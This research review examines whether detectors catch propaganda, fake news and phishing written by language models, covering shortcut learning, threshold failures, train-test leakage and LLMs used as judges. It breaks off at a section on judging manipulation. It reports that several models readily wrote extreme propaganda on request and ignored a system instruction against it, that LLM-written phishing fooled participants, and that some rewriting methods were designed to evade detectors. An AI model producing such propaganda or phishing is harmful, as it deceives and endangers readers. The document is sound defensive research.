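One detector is a fine-tuned transformer that decides whether a whole article is propaganda. Of its 485 propaganda examples, 350 came from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, while 346 of its 359 ordinary examples came from QProp. Because QProp labels articles by outlet, Jose and colleagues relabelled a sample of 500 by hand. They found that at least 96 of the 250 articles from propaganda outlets were ordinary.

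The detector reached an F1 of 0.98 on its test articles. But an article's source corpus was a strong clue to its label. On the combined collection, a rule that labeled every article from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus as propaganda and every article from QProp as ordinary would have scored about 0.83.

The other detector consists of six transformers, one each for name calling, loaded language, doubt, appeal to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation. Each transformer processes one sentence at a time. Their average F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.30 in an earlier attempt to mark exact phrases. To limit false alarms, the researchers counted a technique only if its probability was at least 0.90.

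They then used GPT-4o-mini to extract the main claim, or thesis, from 1,000 QProp articles. One thesis was that Bahrain was ready to welcome more workers from the Philippines. They gave such theses to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 (the version with 8 billion parameters) and Mistral Small 3, with one of two prompts. The propaganda prompt told the model to turn the thesis into an extreme position and argue for it in a "passionate and urgent tone", leaving out opposing views. The neutral prompt asked for an unbiased news article without emotionally charged language. The article detector flagged the following shares:

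| Model | Propaganda prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |

The high rates show that these models complied with the prompt and that the detector recognized their output as propaganda. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the prompt. Because the prompt asked for extreme text, the rates are weak evidence of how well the detector would find subtler propaganda.

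The rates for the neutral prompt could reflect mistakes by the detector or propaganda that the models wrote despite the prompt. Llama's 14.4% is 80 of 553 articles, the same as the number of theses taken from propaganda articles. Some theses may therefore have been slanted already, and Llama may have kept the slant. Jose and colleagues treat all 80 flags as errors, but some could be correct.

The human validation doesn't settle this. Three annotators labelled 200 of Llama's articles without seeing the detector's answers. Cohen's kappa between the detector and each annotator was between 0.86 and 0.97, at least as high as between the annotators. The same three people had relabelled the QProp articles in the training data, so the agreement partly reflects the annotators' shared idea of propaganda.

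High overall agreement can also hide errors on neutral articles. If each prompt produced half of the 200 articles, the detector would have flagged about 14 neutral ones. The annotator who labelled all 200 rejected 13 of the detector's 85 flags. Most of the 14.4% would be false alarms if those 13 were mostly neutral articles, but if they came from the propaganda prompt, Llama did write some propaganda when told not to.

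### How the models' techniques differed from people's

Jose and colleagues also compared the number of techniques per article in propaganda written by the models and by humans. They left out the technique called "doubt" because agreement between the detector and one annotator was almost zero (0.03).

| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | More | More | More |
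| Exaggeration or minimisation | More | More | More |
| Flag-waving | About 3 times as much | More | More |
| Appeal to fear | About 4 times as much | No clear difference | About twice as much |
| Name calling | No clear difference | About a third as much | About half as much |

The prompt probably explains part of this pattern. A model told to be passionate, urgent and uncompromising will use more loaded language than the average writer at a partisan website, who has no such instruction. The table therefore describes how these models carry out one particular request, and doesn't show that their propaganda is generally more emotional than people's.

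The larger ratios are also uncertain. The researchers checked the technique counts by comparing the detector's count for each article with the annotators', but they treated all counts of four or more as the same. The weighted kappa was 0.70 to 0.75 for loaded language and 0.40 to 0.52 for flag-waving, appeal to fear and name calling. Because an article with five appeals to fear was treated the same as one with twenty, the comparison can't confirm that GPT-4o used four times as many.

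With the neutral prompt, all three models used less loaded language, name calling and exaggeration than people did in ordinary news, although Llama and Mistral used more flag-waving. This difference could be real, but the detector also labels some harmless sentences as flag-waving.

### What sets off false alarms

Jose and colleagues read sentences that their technique detector had flagged and described its typical mistakes. The explanations in the last column add some points to theirs.

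| Label | Harmless sentence | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flag-waving | Someone is "praying for our state following the earthquake" | The phrase "our state" |
| Appeal to fear | After an earthquake in Anchorage, people wonder when a major one will hit the west coast | A frightening subject |
| Name calling | A reporter notes that fans called a goalkeeper "useless" | An insult that the writer is only reporting |
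| Loaded language | Sugar prices are "languishing at multi-year lows" | A vivid word that is routine in market reports |

In each case, the detector responded to something that often accompanies the technique. But someone who prays for their state after an earthquake isn't using group feeling to argue for anything. A detector that processes single sentences often can't determine whether they are part of an argument. The researchers point out that exaggeration is also hard to detect, because calling an electoral map one of the most gerrymandered in the country may be a plain description.

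A detector's mistakes depend on the subject of the text. A model that writes about earthquakes will get more labels for fear than one that writes about gardening, even if both write neutrally, so models can be compared fairly only if they write about the same subjects, as they did here. Quotations cause a similar problem. A careful reporter who quotes both sides of a bitter dispute may get more labels for name calling than a partisan who paraphrases both.

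The article detector must be using other features of the text besides the number of techniques, because the articles it flagged had only slightly more techniques than the others. Among Llama's neutral articles, the flagged ones had 2.6 techniques on average and the others 2.2. Jose and colleagues suggest that a few more rhetorical cues can push a borderline article over the threshold. For Mistral, the averages were 2.6 and 2.1, but the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller sample of 200 articles.

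### Does fine-tuning remove propaganda or its tone?

Jose and colleagues next tried to stop the models from writing propaganda. They told the models to be factual assistants and produce no propagandistic material, then gave them the propaganda prompt. The instruction made no difference, and the detector still flagged 99% of GPT-4o's articles.

They then compared three methods of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on pairs of articles with the same thesis, one neutral and one propagandistic. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the neutral articles. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to make the neutral article in each pair more probable relative to the propagandistic one. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) does both in a single training process. The researchers tested each version with the original propaganda prompt on 250 new theses.

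| Version of Llama 3.1 | Flagged as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Both measures fell sharply, but they don't always agree. DPO produced slightly fewer techniques per article than SFT, yet the article detector flagged DPO's output twice as often.

Both detectors respond partly to tone, and the training articles also differed in tone. In 553 of the 1,000 pairs, the preferred article was one that Llama had written with the neutral prompt. In the rest, it was a human-written article that the article detector had classed as ordinary. The training therefore pushed Llama towards text that this detector classes as ordinary. Llama could have produced such text while still arguing one side, by writing calmly and leaving out inconvenient facts. The technique labels don't cover such omissions.

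Two annotators who had studied propaganda techniques judged 50 of the ORPO version's articles without knowing the detector's labels. One called 49 of them ordinary and the other called all 50 ordinary. Their agreement with the detector makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned to avoid words that trigger the detector. But the annotators, like the detector, would have had trouble noticing facts that an article left out. Someone would have to compare the articles with fuller accounts of the same events to rule out that they were calm but selective.

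### Chatbots told to be more persuasive

In a smaller comparison from 2025, *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues started with 19 human-written propaganda articles published before ChatGPT's release. Fact-checkers had rated these articles half true or mixed. The researchers gave each one to ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Le Chat and Falcon, and asked for a new article with the same topic, bias and style but a "more persuasive, compelling and stronger tone". They then used the 2023 news list to label the persuasion techniques by hand rather than with automatic detectors.

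All five chatbots used more techniques on average than the original writers. The increase was largest for Grok and DeepSeek and smallest for Le Chat and Falcon. Length doesn't explain the increase, because the chatbots' articles averaged about 440 words and the originals about 465. The chatbots most often added loaded language, and they also used more appeals to fear and authority. Rarer techniques such as name calling became less common, so the machine-written articles resembled each other more than the originals did.

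The results for loaded language match those of Jose and colleagues, as do the results for name calling in two of their three models. This makes it less likely that false alarms alone produced those patterns. Alvestad and colleagues also left direct quotations unlabelled, which avoids the mistake with the goalkeeper. Their findings are preliminary, though, because only one person labelled the texts. They also explicitly asked for a stronger tone, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a chatbot would write without that request.

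Propaganda from a real campaign shows how much an operator's instructions can matter. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 French articles from 84 websites linked to a pro-Russian influence operation with 2,385 articles by journalists at French news outlets. The campaign's articles were vaguer, more subjective and more negative. On average, 11% of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the press articles.

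Part of the reason was visible in the articles. Fifty of the websites had published text from the language model's instructions or its comments on them. One article included a ten-point checklist on which the model had reported its progress. The instructions were to rewrite an existing article in French, not to mention other media, to condemn the French and Ukrainian leaders, and to speak positively of Putin. The ban on mentioning other media could easily lead to fewer quotations. It may also explain why these articles cited fewer sources, while the chatbots that Alvestad and colleagues tested made more appeals to authority.

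In this comparison, the propaganda was machine-written and the ordinary news was human-written. A detector trained on this data could therefore score well by learning to recognize machine-written text. Separating authorship from propaganda requires persuasive text from both people and machines. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, built a benchmark in six languages to test whether machine-written persuasion is harder for detectors to recognize than human-written persuasion.

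### When truthful machine-written news looks fake

A provenance effect is a change in a detector's output caused by who or what wrote the text, not by its content. In news, the clearest evidence of this effect comes from fake-news detectors, which try to predict whether an article is true. This is a different task from labelling propaganda, but researchers use the same kinds of transformer for both.

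Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten transformers on human-written real and fake news and on fake news written by ChatGPT. On a collection of celebrity news, RoBERTa-large, one of the strongest detectors, correctly classified 81% of the human-written real articles, 78% of the human-written fakes, and nearly all of ChatGPT's fakes. ChatGPT also paraphrased real articles for the study. Human raters found the paraphrases about as readable and authentic as the originals, but RoBERTa-large classified only 24% of them as real. The other nine detectors classified between 31% and 58% of them as real.

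The training data made this mistake almost inevitable. Every machine-written article in it was fake, so a detector could label all of them correctly by recognizing ChatGPT's style. That stopped working when Su and colleagues added paraphrased real news to the training data. All ten detectors then classified at least 89% of the paraphrased real articles correctly. RoBERTa-large reached 91%, and its accuracy on human-written fakes rose from 78% to 84%.

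A follow-up study showed that the opposite bias is also possible. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023) varied the share of machine-written articles among the real and fake training examples. When all the real examples were machine-written and all the fake ones human-written, the detector caught only 4% of machine-written fakes, apparently because it had learned to treat machine-written text as real. After the researchers replaced a third of the fake examples with machine-written ones, it caught 98%.

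A detector trained only on human-written articles was fairly accurate on all four types, including both kinds of machine-written news. Jose and colleagues also trained their detectors only on human-written text, so the detectors couldn't have learned from it to treat machine-written articles as propaganda. That shortcut therefore probably doesn't explain why they flagged neutral articles by Llama and Mistral. They flagged 0% of GPT-4o's neutral articles, which also makes it unlikely that they react to machine-written text in general.

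A detector trained on human text can still learn other shortcuts. When Su, Cardie and Nakov moved their RoBERTa detector from celebrity news to political news, its accuracy fell by 52 percentage points on real articles written by humans, but by only 6 on real articles that a machine had paraphrased. Machine authorship therefore can't explain all of this detector's errors. The political test set was small, and some other transformers lost much less accuracy on the human-written articles.

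### Sentiment, style, topic and perplexity

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, studied four shortcuts that can mislead misinformation detectors, whether a person or a language model wrote the text: sentiment, style, topic, and perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to a language model). They linked each property to the label in the training data and reversed the link in the test data. For example, most of the misinformation might be negative and most of the real news positive in the training data, with the reverse in the test data. They compared the results with those of a detector trained on a random sample of the same size.

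The table shows some of the larger falls in accuracy for DeBERTa, a transformer widely used as a classifier.

| Property | Dataset | Random training sample | Link reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Pheme | 90% | 31% |
| Style | Twitter16 | 88% | 41% |
| Topic | Twitter15 | 74% | 48% |
| Perplexity | GossipCop | 79% | 26% |

On other datasets, accuracy hardly changed or rose, and the percentages suggest that some test sets contained only a few dozen texts. But accuracy as low as 26% on a choice between two labels is hard to explain by random guessing alone. The detector must have been applying a rule that had worked in training but was now usually wrong.

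Wan and colleagues also had Llama 3 rewrite the texts to create such links deliberately. When formal or informal tone predicted the label in training and the link was reversed in the test, DeBERTa's average accuracy on 16 datasets fell from 80% to 7%. This is a worst case, because real data would rarely contain a link this strong followed by a complete reversal. After training on texts with an artificial link between sentiment and label, DeBERTa also became better at classifying the sentiment of other texts, although it had not been trained for that task.

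Two prompted language models were much steadier because they didn't learn from the manipulated training data. The change in tone moved their accuracy by less than three percentage points. But they had little accuracy to lose, since they were right only 54% and 59% of the time before the change.

To counter these shortcuts, the researchers had a language model rewrite every text before both training and testing. Paraphrasing raised DeBERTa's accuracy in the tone experiment from 7% to 53%, and summarizing helped more when sentiment was the shortcut. When the texts contained no strong shortcut, rewriting them reduced accuracy slightly.

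Neutral paraphrasing would be a risky remedy for a propaganda detector. It keeps what matters for judging whether an article is true, but it can remove the loaded language that a propaganda detector is meant to find. For example, rewriting "this heartless raid on our pool" as "the decision to close our pool" removes the technique along with the shortcut. Adding paraphrased articles to the training data, as Su, Zhuo and colleagues did, raises the same problem. The truth label still applies after a faithful paraphrase, but someone has to check whether each persuasion technique is still present.

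### Newer models as judges

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested whether newer prompted models make similar mistakes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 1,800 real articles from GossipCop, a collection of mostly celebrity news, using only the text. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the entertainment articles fake and 12.1% of the hard news, such as politics and crime. DeepSeek's rates were 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude and Gemini very rarely called real articles in either genre fake, but that alone doesn't show how many fake articles they would catch.

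The difference between genres could come from the lively style of entertainment news or from its subject. Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 real entertainment articles in the style of hard news while keeping their main claims. If style were the main problem, the models should have labeled fewer of the rewritten articles fake. Instead, GPT-5.2 labeled 32% of them fake, up from 22% of the originals, while DeepSeek's rate stayed at 10%. Lai also read a sample of the models' explanations, which often described claims about private life as impossible to verify or entertainment journalism in general as unreliable, and changing the style would do little about either objection.

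The rise for GPT-5.2 may not be due to machine authorship, because the rewriting also changed the articles' style. GPT-5.2 newly flagged seven articles and cleared two that it had flagged before, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Its judgments may also vary when the text stays the same, as DeepSeek's did. When Lai gave DeepSeek the 249 real entertainment articles that it had classified as fake, with the same prompt and the randomness setting at zero, it classified 94 of them as real.

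## Do phishing detectors work on language-model text?

Some phishing detectors do about as well on machine-written email as on human-written email, while others miss nearly all the phishing that a particular language model writes. Studies disagree partly because they compare phishing with different sets of legitimate mail. The choice of legitimate mail matters because a language model can change the wording of phishing and harmless messages in the same way.

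### Ten detectors without retraining

Chen, Wu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, in *SoK*. They ran five detectors from academic research and five from industry as released, with no further training. The test emails came from public collections less than three years old, with no reports that any of the detectors had been trained on them. The researchers calculated MCC separately for human-written and machine-written mail, with phishing and legitimate messages in both groups.

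Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine-written mail. Six of them show the range:

| Detector | MCC, human-written | MCC, machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ScamLLM | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| PiMRef | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The decline was less uniform than "nine of ten" suggests. The large drops were in detectors that had worked reasonably well on human-written mail. PiMRef was barely better than chance on that mail, so its score had almost no room to fall, and Rspamd's fell by only 0.02. Mail filters such as Rspamd and SpamAssassin also normally use evidence about the sender, which a collection of texts may lack, so their low scores don't reliably indicate how well they work on a mail server.

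Chen and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of machine authorship, because the two groups of emails came from different collections. Pajola and colleagues found that detectors often lose as much performance when they are trained on one collection of human-written mail and tested on another.

### Same prompts, different language models

A narrower test in the same study avoids this problem by keeping the prompts and procedure fixed and changing only the model that wrote the phishing. SecureNet's MCC was 0.64 for phishing by Llama and Ministral, 0.35 for GPT-5.4, 0.25 for Gemini, 0.20 for DeepSeek and 0.19 for Claude. PhishingV3, the best of the industrial detectors, scored between 0.47 and 0.50 for five of the models but only 0.05 for DeepSeek. A good result on one model's phishing is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do well on another's.

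SecureNet detected only 7.4% of the phishing messages written by DeepSeek, while XGBoost, a detector that analyses writing style and was designed for machine-written phishing, detected 87.8%. But both detectors had an MCC of 0.20. If half of the test messages were phishing, these figures imply that XGBoost also flagged about 72% of the legitimate messages, while SecureNet flagged almost none.

A test set that contains only phishing can't reveal such false alarms. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that a trained detector was effective on phishing written by ChatGPT and Llama. The researchers tested it on 88 phishing emails, hand-picked from about 300 for realism and adherence to the prompt. That is too few to compare models, and the hand-picking makes it hard to know how well the detector would do on everything the two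 models wrote.

Adding machine-written legitimate mail helps only if the same models write both kinds. *PhishLLM* (Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui, 2026) uses 9,159 Japanese emails from a Llama and a Mistral model, each in its original version and in a version fine-tuned on 20 real phishing emails. The fine-tuned versions wrote 5,570 emails and the original versions wrote 3,589, which exactly match the numbers of phishing and legitimate emails in the set. A detector could apparently get every label right by recognizing which version wrote the email. Many emails also ended with a note that they were simulations, which the models added in reaction to the malicious request, and the researchers left these notes in. The best detectors' accuracy of about 95% could therefore have little to do with phishing.

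### When ordinary mail becomes persuasive too

Chen and colleagues also examined whether persuasive language still separates phishing from legitimate mail when a model writes both. They used an existing classifier to score every message for 21 pairs of Cialdini's six original principles, such as authority with scarcity, including each principle paired with itself.

For each pair, they measured the separation with a rank-biserial correlation. Every phishing message is compared with every legitimate one, and the correlation is the share of comparisons in which the phishing message scores higher minus the share in which the legitimate one does. It is 1 if phishing messages always score higher and 0 if neither kind tends to.

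In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on every reported pair, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.30. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.30 means the phishing message scores higher in 65% of comparisons, which is useful but far from sufficient. In machine-written mail, phishing still scored significantly higher on only two pairs, with correlations of 0.04 and 0.03, or about 52% of comparisons. Legitimate mail scored slightly higher on twelve pairs, and the other seven showed no significant difference.

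This could happen because models write less persuasive phishing or because they write more persuasive legitimate mail. To find out which, the researchers calculated how much the typical score changed within each kind of mail. Write *r<sub>p</sub>*(*x*) for the score of message *x* on pair *p*. The change in phishing is

$$\delta_p^P = \text{median of } r_p \text{ in machine-written phishing} - \text{median of } r_p \text{ in human-written phishing}$$

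and the change in legitimate (benign) mail is

$$\delta_p^B = \text{median of } r_p \text{ in machine-written legitimate mail} - \text{median of } r_p \text{ in human-written legitimate mail}$$

The difference between these two differences shows whether phishing changed more than legitimate mail:

$$\kappa_p = \delta_p^P - \delta_p^B$$

When liking forms a pair with itself, the median was 0.699 higher in machine-written phishing than in human-written phishing. In legitimate mail it was 0.807 higher. So

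$$\kappa = 0.699 - 0.807 = -0.108$$

κ also equals the amount by which phishing exceeds legitimate mail when machines write both, minus the same amount when people write both. A κ of −0.108 therefore means that this gap was 0.108 smaller in machine-written mail. For authority with reciprocity, the changes were 0.173 and 0.265, which gives a κ of −0.092. Most of the other pairs also had a negative κ.

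Machine-written phishing was more persuasive than human-written phishing by this measure, but the increase was even larger for legitimate mail. A model asked to write a reminder about a staff survey might thank the reader warmly and mention how many colleagues have already replied. It might do the same in a fake reminder, so the friendly tone no longer helps to tell them apart.

These scores come from a classifier made for good-faith requests, not phishing. It may score machine-written text higher because the text is fluent and polite, even where a human reader would find no more persuasion in it. To rule this out, people would have to label a sample from all four groups without knowing who or what wrote each text.

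Gutierrez, Villegas-Ch and Govea (2026), in *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails*, used simple word lists instead. They compared 4,986 phishing emails written by GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.2 and Llama 3.3 with 5,000 older phishing emails, which they treated as human-written. Polite phrases, appeals to authority, time pressure and calls to action were each about three times as frequent in the machine-written emails. Much of the increase comes from the prompts, which gave the models a sender such as a tax authority, a pretext that often included a deadline, and an action to request. Politeness wasn't in the prompts, so its increase is better evidence of the models' own style. The study included no legitimate mail, so it can't show whether harmless messages change in the same way.

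Machine-written phishing is also closer to legitimate email in its vocabulary than older phishing is, according to a comparison of weighted word counts in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026). The paper concludes that such phishing is more likely to escape detection, but similar vocabulary alone doesn't establish this, because two emails can share nearly all their words and differ in a single request for a password.

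More persuasive wording does not affect every detector in the same way. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, high scores for liking were more common in phishing that SecureNet missed, but also in phishing that XGBoost and Rspamd caught. When SecureNet and PhishingV3 disagreed, the difference was mostly in explicit cues such as urgency and requests to log in, and conversational wording made no significant difference. These detectors evidently respond to different parts of an email, so no single change in style explains all their errors.

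### A false-positive budget of 1% becomes 20%

*CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) begins with the problem of false alarms rather than missed phishing. Suppose a hospital wants its detector to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. It needs a sample of legitimate emails to set the threshold, but privacy rules make it hard to collect and label its own. It therefore uses a public collection and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of those emails exceed.

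To test this practice, the researchers trained detectors on phishing from the Nazario corpus and legitimate mail from SpamAssassin, and set the thresholds on the same sources. They then ran the detectors on DataPhish 2025, an earlier dataset by Toth and colleagues that contains 3,075 human-written emails and three language-model rewrites of each. The first three detectors in the table learned from both phishing and legitimate mail. Two of them use embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning.

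| Detector | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 22.9% | 98.2% |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 20.2% | 99.7% |
| Comparison with the most similar phishing and legitimate emails | 22.5% | 100.0% |
| CyberCane | 5.4% | 86.4% |

A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. The false alarm rate depended heavily on the mail used to set the threshold. The two logistic regression detectors flagged 9% and 11% of legitimate emails when their thresholds were set on varied mail from CEAS, but 72% and 94% when they were set on Ling-Spam, whose legitimate mail comes from one academic mailing list.

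CyberCane, the researchers' own detector, measures only how closely an email resembles known phishing. It finds the three most similar phishing emails, with similarities σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃, and combines them:

$$n = 0.65\,\sigma_1 + 0.35 \times \frac{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_3}{3}$$

For example, similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give a score of 0.52 + 0.245 = 0.765. Fixed rules for signs such as urgent language can raise the score further. Legitimate mail affects the threshold but not the score. Hakim and colleagues expected this design to help because one phishing campaign reaches many organizations, whereas ordinary mail differs between organizations.

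The idea reduced false positives, but CyberCane's rate was still more than five times the budget, and it rose to 26.9% when the threshold came from Ling-Spam. Its recall was also lower than the other detectors'. But the improvement did come from leaving legitimate mail out of the score, since a version that used word counts instead of embeddings also had a false-positive rate of only 4.5%.

### Good ranking, wrong threshold

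A detector can raise too many false alarms for two different reasons. The (invented) scores below illustrate them.

| | Old legitimate mail | New legitimate mail | New phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold failure | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| Ranking failure | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.70 | 0.10 to 0.80 |

In both rows, a threshold of 0.10 makes no errors on the old mail but flags much of the new legitimate mail. In the upper row, every phishing email still scores higher than every legitimate one, so raising the threshold to 0.50 removes all the errors. In the lower row, the scores overlap, so any threshold that prevents all false alarms also misses some phishing.

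The AUROC measures ranking without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a random phishing email scores higher than a random legitimate one. On DataPhish, the three trained detectors had AUROCs between 0.977 and 0.989, so Hakim and colleagues conclude that the detectors ranked emails well and that their errors came from the thresholds.

That is mostly right, but their figures suggest that the ranking suffered too. When they used the correct labels to choose thresholds that flagged exactly 1% of DataPhish's legitimate mail, the three detectors caught only 66% to 74% of the phishing. Detectors of the same types trained on other DataPhish emails caught 86% to 94% at similar false-positive rates. AUROC covers all thresholds, so it can stay high even when a detector has become worse at the strict thresholds a hospital would need.

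Gutierrez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different task, distinguishing human-written from machine-written phishing. When they trained a detector on one language model's emails and tested it on another's, F1 was on average 28 percentage points lower than when they tested it on emails from the model used in training, although AUROC stayed above 0.96. After they adjusted the threshold using a labelled sample of the new model's emails, the F1 gap shrank to 4 points.

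An organization without labelled mail can try to adjust the threshold using the scores of its incoming mail. Hakim and colleagues assumed that these scores would form two groups and treated the lower group as legitimate. This mostly worked when trained detectors were applied to a different older collection. On DataPhish, detectors whose legitimate training mail came from SpamAssassin or CEAS still had false-positive rates of 5% to 10%.

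### Test emails with siblings in the training data

Hakim and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier evaluation of their own system. They had split DataPhish at random, although every email in it has three other versions. As a result, 2,211 of the 2,300 test emails (96%) had another version in the training data. The old system detected 99.7% of the phishing among those emails but only 82.1% among the other 89.

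DataPhish also overlaps with older data. About 600 of the 900 phishing emails in a typical test set belonged to families that nearly duplicated something in the Nazario training data. A detector could classify these emails correctly by matching them to ones in its training data.

For the results above, the researchers grouped all versions and near-duplicates of each email and kept each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. This reduced 12,300 emails to 2,699 independent groups. Datasets of language-model rewrites need the same precaution, because rewrites can look like new examples when they mostly repeat old ones.

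### Does rewriting hide phishing from a detector?

With this stricter split, Hakim and colleagues trained detectors on human-written DataPhish emails and tested them on model-written versions of other emails and, for comparison, on human-written emails.

| Detector | Recall, human-written | Recall, rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 91.6% | 92.6% |
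| Comparison with similar phishing and legitimate emails | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| CyberCane | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| CyberCane's method with word counts | 44.0% | 27.2% |

Only the version of CyberCane that relied on shared words lost recall. False-positive rates stayed at or below 1.2%.

Chen and colleagues got a less reassuring result. They rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages with three methods and found that the choice of method significantly changed what detectors caught. SecureNet's MCC was 0.74 for one method and 0.46 for another. Subject matter can't explain the difference, because the original messages were the same for each method.

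The two studies differ on whether rewriting defeats detectors, but neither gives a general answer because they tested different rewrites and different detectors. The DataPhish rewrites are paraphrases, while Chen and colleagues included rewriting methods that researchers had developed to make phishing harder to detect. Hakim and colleagues also trained their detectors on mail from the collection they tested, whereas Chen and colleagues used released detectors trained on other mail. Trained detectors can therefore withstand ordinary paraphrasing when the surrounding mail is familiar, but a downloaded detector may not withstand every kind of rewriting.

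The studies also used different measures. Chen and colleagues tested each detector at a fixed threshold, so we can't tell from their results whether SecureNet was bad at ranking DeepSeek's phishing emails above legitimate ones or just needed a lower threshold. SecureNet missed more than nine in ten of those phishing emails, whereas the thresholds in CyberCane's tests were too low and caused false alarms.

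Hakim and colleagues attribute the excess false positives to a change in legitimate mail rather than to phishing written by language models. Their best evidence comes from a test without machine-written text, in which they kept the phishing the same and swapped only the legitimate mail among three old collections. Unfamiliar human-written mail was enough to push even the better of two trained detectors over the 1% false-positive budget in four of the six combinations, with rates from 7.6% to 58.4%.

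Machine writing could still account for part of the 20% on DataPhish, because three quarters of its legitimate emails are also rewrites. The low false-positive rates in the rewriting test suggest that paraphrasing adds little. But a paraphrase keeps most of what a person chose to write, while an email that a model composes from scratch may include flattery or a deadline that no person chose to include. The persuasion scores matter for these emails because, if models make their own harmless messages more persuasive, a threshold based on human-written mail may be wrong for those messages even when it works for paraphrases.

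### Prompted language models as detectors

A prompted language model doesn't learn from an old email collection, so it avoids some of these problems. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the sender, subject and body of 381 emails and asked how likely each was to be suspicious. They counted an email as flagged if it scored above 50%.

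| Emails | Number | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 11% | 0% |
| Machine-written phishing sent to participants | 51 | 15% | 100% |
| Phishing by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 2% | 100% |
| Phishing by o1-preview | 50 | 4% | 100% |
| Phishing by GPT-4o | 50 | 14% | 100% |
| Phishing by Llama 3.1 | 50 | 22% | 100% |
| Phishing by GPT-3.5 | 50 | 50% | 100% |
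| Phishing from public databases | 53 | 69% | 81% |
| Phishing by human experts | 9 | 55% | 100% |

GPT-4o was worse at detecting machine-written phishing than ordinary phishing, while Claude was better at it. So whether machine-written phishing is harder to detect depends on the detector. More than half of the participants who received the machine-written emails clicked the link.

A different threshold would not have fixed GPT-4o's performance in every category. It gave legitimate emails an average suspicion score of 22 and phishing emails written by GPT-3.5 an average of 50, so a lower threshold might have caught more of the GPT-3.5 emails. But phishing emails written by Claude averaged 24, almost the same as legitimate ones.

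Claude's overall detection rate was 97.25% with no false alarms, but the lack of false alarms is weak evidence because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of such mail would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right. The legitimate emails came from the researchers' own inboxes, while all the machine-written phishing came from one tool using the same prompt template. Claude often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, so its success may depend partly on the address rather than the wording. A fairer test would include harmless emails written by the same tool, such as genuine invitations to collaborate on research.

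Detection also depended on the question in the prompt. In a preliminary 2024 test of five models on 20 emails, Heiding and colleagues first asked what each email's intention was, then asked directly how suspicious it seemed. They conclude that the direct question improved detection without adding false alarms, but they also report that Mistral flagged many legitimate emails when asked this way.

Hakim and colleagues tested two other prompted models on DataPhish, which has far more legitimate mail. Llama 3.3 70B caught 83.7% of phishing with a false-positive rate of 0.2%, without a threshold set on older mail. The model gpt-oss-120b flagged 6% to 8% of legitimate emails at its default threshold. With a threshold set on SpamAssassin mail, its false-positive rate fell to 0.7%, but it caught only 56% of the phishing. Prompting thus made the detectors less dependent on old mail, but results still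 differed greatly between models.

The same is true of the newer models that Toth and colleagues tested on their later dataset, in which six of every seven emails are model-written variants of an original. Using only the subject and body, Qwen-2.5-72B mistook just 29 valid emails for phishing, far fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it classified far more phishing emails as valid than Gemini, which did so only 33 times. Qwen was less accurate on the variants than on the originals, while Gemini was equally accurate or up to two percentage points better. These accuracies also include confusion between spam and valid mail, so they don't measure the effect of rewriting on phishing detection alone.

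## Can language models judge manipulation in conversation?

LLM judges detect blatant manipulation well. On borderline cases, their agreement with people can be close to chance, but people often disagree with each other too. Developers still use these judges because reading thousands of conversations by hand is slow and expensive.

### How to build an LLM judge

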